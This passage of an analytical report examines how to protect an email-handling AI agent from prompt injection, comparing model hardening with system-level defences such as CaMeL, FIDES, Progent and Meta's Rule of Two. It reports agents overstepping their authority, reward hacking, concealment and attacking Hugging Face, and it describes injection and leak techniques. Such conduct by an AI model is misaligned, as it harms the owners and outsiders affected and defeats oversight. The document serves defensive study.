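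An agent also acts repeatedly, so if the inbox agent overstepped as rarely as it makes ordinary mistakes, it would still do so about seven times a year. The firm can block a fraudster after a failed attempt, but it can't block its own agent without stopping the work, and a new copy of the same model would have the same tendencies. Agents can also learn from one another. At OpenAI, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could use the results.

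Those experiments are the best evidence that the agents had aims beyond their assigned tasks, since an agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to help the others. But many of the volunteers had already concluded that they would fail. OpenAI also offers the less dramatic explanation that the agents had learned to cooperate in training and carried the habit into a setting where it was inappropriate. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity that the incident was "a major warning shot". One reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, using communication and concealment to do so.

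The owner can decide on a payment cap without settling this question. The question matters more for harms that software can't reliably block, such as a leak of the price list. Training the model to ignore planted instructions would protect the list from some outsiders, but not from an agent that sends the list to settle a dispute. One threat model is therefore enough for limits that hold whatever the model does. Where the firm relies on the model's behaviour, it has to test separately for the agent overstepping its authority.

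### Which parts of adversarial robustness help?

The assumption that an attacker knows the defence applies even more strongly to the agent, because it works inside the defended system. Focusing on worst cases is also useful, but testers need to vary the agent's circumstances rather than what an attacker writes. These circumstances include how difficult the task is, what access the agent has and whether it has a permitted way to finish. The ExploitGym results suggest starting with impossible tasks. For example, the inbox agent's tester could ask it to settle a dispute that nobody can settle without revealing the price list.

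A good result in such a test may not carry over to real work. Mythos 5's reasoning treated the real internet as a simulation, and a model could also behave more cautiously in a simulation than in the firm's mailbox.

Resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because no user was trying to get around the rules. Resistance to planted instructions might have slowed the attack's spread. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI now plans to train agents to be "adversarially robust over non-verified channels", which would include messages from unknown agents. However, the agent that started the board was responding to an impossible task, not to another agent's message. Most agents that joined the attack also gave reasons related to their own tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took part even though OpenAI had trained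 GPT-5.6 against large numbers of planted instructions.

The robustness of the systems that score an agent during training may matter more. Gleave warned in 2023 that a main system could learn to exploit weaknesses in the helper model that trains it, and OpenAI found a similar problem in its records. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment.

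A scorer that recognised the copied library would have withheld that reward. But stricter scoring can't be enough on its own, because the agents attacked Hugging Face after overestimating how strict the scorer was. A model that has learned to pass by any means may respond to a better check by attacking it.

OpenAI also reports that in preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and standing instructions from its commercial coding agent reduced their tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. This is encouraging for customers, but the company ran the measurement itself, on a single set of tests. The agents in July were also told to use only the specified flaw, and many of them looked for ways around that restriction.

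An agent is also less likely to need a forbidden route if it has an acceptable way to stop. A few of the agents at OpenAI considered reporting the break-in but saw no way to reach a person. The inbox agent's owner can tell it to leave the clerk any dispute it can't settle, and make sure nobody counts this as a failure.

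## Should the model or the surrounding system be made robust?

An instruction to leave difficult disputes for the clerk helps only if the model follows it, whereas ordinary software enforces a payment cap whatever the model does. The fifth premise of the argument for urgency is that the software, people and rules around the model do not yet prevent the harm. If software limits like the cap could already prevent it, developers would have much less reason to hurry to make the model itself robust.

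### Harden the model, contain it, or do both

A model that reliably ignored planted instructions could take on any task, and its owner wouldn't have to write rules for it. OpenAI has invested heavily in hardening its models through GPT-Red, and Meta SecAlign takes the same approach.

Others assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and try to limit what it can then do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to take this approach, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers similar advice. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, support it by comparison with SQL injection, which developers addressed by changing how programs build queries rather than by getting better at recognising malicious ones.

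Narisetty and colleagues also cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The owner of such a model will have fewer incidents, but her losses have no upper limit.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind lean towards making both the model and the surrounding system robust, with several layers of defence. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). It notes that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

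A limit counts as a system-level defence only if it still holds after an attacker has fooled the model. Narisetty and colleagues borrow three requirements from a 1972 study of computer security. The software that checks actions must cover all of them, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. The inbox agent's payment check would miss some payments if the agent could also log in to the bank's website. The agent could tamper with the check if it could edit the list of confirmed accounts, as it could before the owner fixed this. If the check were another language model, nobody could verify it.

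### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave owners a simple way to recognise an agent that an attacker could use to steal data: it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. By planting an instruction in that content, the attacker can get the agent to send him private data.

Outside communication includes email, but an agent can also send data out by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. When researchers reported these leaks, companies usually fixed them by closing the outgoing route. But a user who combines tools from several makers can recreate all three conditions without noticing, and no single maker can prevent that. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker with 100 independent attempts has more than a 99% chance of getting at least one past such a filter.

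The inbox agent meets all three conditions. Its owner could remove one by moving the price list, the contracts and old correspondence where the agent can't reach them. That would protect her secrets, but a forged invoice could still cost her money, because a thief doesn't need private data to receive a payment. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only the theft of data.

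### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta closed that gap by broadening the conditions. Its rule covers three properties: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session, which begins with a fresh prompt. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

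Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, so its remedies carry over easily to the inbox agent.

| What the firm restricts | How it works | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent reads mail only from senders the clerk has approved | New customers wait until morning, and a criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox still gets through |
| Sensitive access | The agent cannot open private files or use the bank account | It can no longer match invoices to orders or pay them |
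| Outside action | The agent writes only to approved recipients and pays only confirmed accounts, and the clerk approves everything else | Replies to strangers wait until morning |

Restricting outside action suits the firm best, because most of its mail and nearly all its payments go to people it already knows. Meta also lets an agent switch between configurations during a session if the order is safe. For example, the inbox agent could look up a new supplier on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the contracts.

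With outside action restricted, the agent still reads strangers' mail and writes the clerk a summary of the night. A fraudster's email could lead the agent to report falsely that a supplier had confirmed its new account by phone, and the clerk might then add the account to the list herself. Meta says the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome, but here the misinformation could lead directly to a payment to the fraudster.

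In a later addition to his post, Willison also objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted content and the power to change things as safe. An inbox agent that couldn't open private files or make payments could still send insults to every customer who wrote in.

Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. The agent might read a stranger's email on Monday, save a note, and rely on that note on Tuesday in a session that reads no outside mail. Tuesday's session seems to have only two of the three properties, but the stranger's claim still influences it. The owner can prevent this only by treating the notes as untrusted, as the firm's threat model does.

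### How CaMeL would handle an invoice

The Rule of Two takes whole abilities away from an agent, whereas CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets the agent keep them but controls which data can affect which action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL, and Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

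CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. It stores its answers under names such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can pass on a name without reading the answer.

Suppose the owner tells the inbox agent to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice if it matches the purchase order. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

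```
invoice = latest_invoice("paper supplier")
details = ask_reader("Find the amount, account and order number", invoice)
order = find_order(details.order_number)
if details.amount == order.amount:
    pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

Text in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the invoice.

A program called an interpreter then carries out the plan line by line. It fetches the invoice and records its origin as outside the firm. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an amount, an account number and an order number. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the price list, the system does not forward it, because the quarantined model has no tool for sending files and the plan has no step that sends one.

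However, a fraudulent invoice might trick the quarantined model into returning the fraudster's account number. CaMeL's designers pointed out this weakness in Willison's 2023 design. Their solution is to attach a record, called a capability, to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it. When the interpreter derives one value from another, the record carries over. The account number therefore counts as untrusted, because the invoice it was taken from came from outside.

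Before making the payment, the interpreter checks a policy set by the owner. The inbox agent's policy could allow payment only to accounts on the clerk's list and hold any other payment for her approval. Even a fraudster who completely fooled the quarantined model would receive nothing unless the clerk approved the payment.

The same records can protect secrets. If only the firm's staff may read the price list, the restriction also applies to any text the agent derives from it, even if the agent rewords the prices. The firm's threat model included no guarantee for the price list, so this would be a gain. But the agent then couldn't quote a price to a new customer without the clerk's approval.

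### The price of a fixed plan

Researchers often test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. If running the inbox agent's model costs $10 a night, CaMeL would raise that to about $28, still far less than the cost of one false invoice.

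*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some attacks in AgentDojo overwrite information the agent needs. In one task, the agent must pay a bill, but the planted text replaces the bill's contents. No agent could finish that task, so completion rates under attack are somewhat too low, probably for defended and undefended agents alike.

The choice of model also affects the result. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of two defences, CaMeL and DRIFT, with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time in every reported combination of model and defence, but the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack ranged from about a quarter to two-thirds.

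Planning in advance also requires more preparation. An ordinary agent can work out how to read a tool's result once it arrives, but CaMeL's planner writes the program before then, so someone must first describe the format of every tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, treats this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a firm with a dozen stable tools, but less so for one that adds tools every week.

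### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model see more as it works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents the design, which adapts an old technique for labeling data and tracking the labels as a program runs. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains, FIDES gives each item one label for integrity (whether it is trustworthy) and another for confidentiality (how secret it is).

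When an agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If a stranger's email is untrusted but public, and the price list is trusted but secret, a reply that draws on both is untrusted and secret:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for the least strict label that is at least as strict as both originals. A policy might forbid the agent from basing payments on untrusted data or sending secret data outside the firm. Under that policy, the agent could not base a payment on this reply or send it outside the firm.

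The simplest version of the technique gives one label to the whole prompt. Once the inbox agent had read a stranger's email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, so it would lose its payment tool after the first message of the night. FIDES avoids this by storing results in variables that the planning model can't see, but only when showing them would make the prompt's label stricter. The firm's public delivery calendar is neither untrusted nor secret, so the planner can read it and use it to change its next step. CaMeL's planner has to write its program without seeing such results.

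Sometimes the planner needs to know something about a hidden item. FIDES lets a model inspect a variable while software restricts the form of its answer. For instance, the inbox agent could find out whether a message is an invoice, an order or a complaint, and the software would allow only those three answers. An attacker might cause a wrong answer but couldn't use it to pass on an instruction.

Narisetty and colleagues found no headline figure for FIDES's performance penalty to compare with CaMeL's. They also note that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If the firm adds a tool for reading scanned letters and forgets to label its output, the agent will trust letters from strangers. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the clerk would be interrupted more often.

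### An output filter with no recorded leaks

Two experiments from 2026 tested defences written in code against attackers that adapted. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's instructions. An attacking model sent ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds, and used the most successful ones to write better attacks. The attacker and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

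Most of the defences looked strong after 25 rounds, but those that relied on the model later failed. Written warnings failed in round 49, tags around the user's text in round 84, and warnings at both ends of the prompt in round 277. A filter on incoming messages, which combined fixed patterns with a screening model, failed in round 39. The only defence that withstood the attacks on its own was an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the output filter, alone or combined with the other defences, but the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

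The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the output filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact text. If the chatbot had reworded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the program would have counted no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Another of their results is more favourable to the model. When they combined all the defences but removed the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a worst score of 0.1. One exact secret would have scored 0.3, so the attacker had obtained only fragments, such as phrases from the instructions. At least in that run, several imperfect defences together protected the secrets much better than any one did alone.

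The study tested a chatbot whose user was the attacker, not an agent reading email from strangers. Some of its authors also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. For the inbox agent, an exact-text filter would suit an access key, since a thief needs every character. It would do little to protect the price list, because a competitor can use a rounded or reworded price just as well. Keeping keys in separate software where the model never sees them, as Deep and colleagues suggest, would be even better.

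### A policy under adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks the name and details of every tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary software applies the rules, but a language model writes them for each task and can revise them as results arrive. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without changing the agent's code, whereas CaMeL requires them to rewrite that code. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that makes agent-security tools, and describe their June results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

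The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules and tried to get it to permit a harmful action. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs on part of AgentDojo. Task completion rates were measured under the standard attack.

| Kind of task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
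|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack messages | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack to about a sixth of its original level. The adaptive result is less informative because the better-informed attacker did worse. Gilmer and colleagues treat this pattern, called hardness inversion, as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence.

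The experiment was also small, with eight user tasks of each kind, and it used a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. It did not include an attack that reached its goal using only permitted actions.

In this setting, Progent's protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. In office work, Progent halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, since the agent ignored them all even without it. A stronger model might write better rules, so that the agent fails fewer tasks.

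Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems mostly against fixed collections of attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had looked secure under the same kind of testing. The warning matters most where a model writes a policy, because attackers can try to persuade the model. It matters less for a program that only compares an account number with a list. Such a program may have a bug, but an engineer can find and fix it.

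### What policies and plans leave out

The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write security policies and keep them up to date, and they may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

The owner of a small firm can easily write a rule that only listed accounts may receive money. It is much harder to write a rule about which customers may see which prices. If the rule is too loose, the agent may leak prices, and if it is too strict, the clerk will get so many approval requests that she stops reading them.

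Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems generally label whatever the user types as trusted, so if the clerk pastes a stranger's email into her request, the privileged model will treat the stranger's words as hers.

Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper that acknowledges its designs stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. But the inbox agent's standing instruction is to deal with whatever arrives. A customer may write that her order is going to an old address, and ask the firm to redirect it and add two boxes if they will arrive by Friday. The agent can't know what to do until it has read the email, so untrusted content has to influence its plan. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which of these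 tasks can be secured.

The firm can work around part of the problem by writing fixed plans for invoices, order confirmations and other common messages. If these plans cover 170 of the 200 messages that arrive each night, the clerk will have 30 left to handle in the morning, which would take her an hour at two minutes each. A paper merchant might accept that, but a law firm would gain much less from the agent because its messages are less predictable.

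A correct plan can also act on a false fact. CaMeL handles one form of agent data injection well, because an account number taken from a forged email stays marked as untrusted however convincing the forgery is. But some facts have to come from outside. If the paper supplier delivers ten boxes but bills for the twelve the firm ordered, the amount matches the order and the account is on the list. The plan pays the invoice because none of its steps checks how many boxes arrived. CaMeL also isn't designed to stop attacks whose only result is misleading text, such as a false summary for the clerk.

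An agent's behaviour can reveal secrets even when no secret text leaves the firm. Suppose the agent's plan is to accept a supplier's offer if it is below the price the firm currently pays. Each acceptance or refusal reveals up to one bit about that price, so ten replies could distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible prices. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two indirect leaks of this general kind in CaMeL itself. A human negotiator leaks information in the same way, but may notice when a supplier sends ten offers in one night.

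### Previewing an action with another model

Because policies take so much work, developers might prefer to let another model judge each action. Meta is researching whether "oversight agents" could approve some of the actions that people now approve. Another proposal is to use a world model, which predicts what an action would do without carrying it out. The agent could then cancel a command if the predicted result looked harmful.

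In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such previews are on cases chosen to be difficult. They ran 700 short scripts, covering seven sources of error, in an isolated environment and compared the real results with predictions from two public world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model.

Qwen's model correctly predicted a script's exit code, which normally shows whether the script succeeded, 91% of the time. It predicted the exact output only 48% of the time. Meta's model scored 77% on exit codes and 23% on exact output. For scripts that depended on outside conditions, such as the state of a network connection, Qwen's model got the output wrong 95% of the time.

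That 95% comes from the category where Qwen's model did worst. Many of the errors may be harmless, because a prediction counts as a failure whether it gets the time of day wrong or misses the deletion of important files. Planted instructions mostly failed against Qwen's model, which correctly predicted the output of 96% of the scripts containing them. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that world models may resist such instructions because their training teaches them to simulate programs rather than do what a text says.

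The models' overly optimistic predictions are more worrying, because an owner most needs a preview when something is about to go wrong. Qwen's model predicted the correct exit code for 97% of scripts that finished cleanly, but for only about half of those that ran out of time or memory. In a longer test, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

Better training would fix some of these errors, but no model can predict a result that depends on facts it doesn't have. If a world model previews the inbox agent's payment to a supplier's new account, and it has read the same forged email as the agent, it will probably predict that the payment settles the invoice. The firm could use the preview as an extra warning, but the clerk's phone call is a better check, so the firm shouldn't release money just because the preview looks fine.

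### How much work is left for the model

A simple formula shows where hardening and software limits each help. Suppose attackers make n attempts a year, each attempt fools the model with probability p, the software lets through a share q of the actions that result, and each harmful action costs L. The expected yearly loss is:

n × p × q × L

Hardening the model lowers p, the chance that a hostile email makes it fail. Policies lower q, the chance that a failure leads to a payment, and payment caps lower L, the loss per payment. If 1,000 hostile emails arrive in a year and p is 0.5%, the model will fail about five times. If each failure loses $1,900, the firm would lose $9,500 without software limits. Software that stopped nine in ten of those payments would cut the loss to $950. To get the same result from hardening alone, the developer would have to reduce p to 0.05%.

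For payments to unconfirmed accounts, q is zero as long as the software works, so a more robust model would save the firm nothing. When an agent has to quote prices to strangers, q is close to one because software can rarely distinguish a reasonable quote from a leak, so nearly all the protection has to come from the model.

An owner can't safely take p from one test and q from another. Attackers who know that the software blocks new accounts will try something else, such as a false summary that persuades the clerk to confirm one. The owner therefore has to measure q against attackers who face the model and the software together, which is the kind of testing that Narisetty and colleagues find missing.

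The fifth premise is therefore false for some harms. Where a simple rule can identify the harmful action, an owner can already prevent the harm, and she should install a limit instead of waiting for a better model. The premise still holds for agents without such limits, for open-ended requests and for harm done through words. In the last two cases, system-level defences do little to weaken the case for urgent work on the model.

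Hardening the model also makes software limits less burdensome. Each time a planted instruction causes the model to request a forbidden payment, the policy may send the clerk another approval request. A more robust model would trigger fewer of these, so she would be more likely to read each one carefully.
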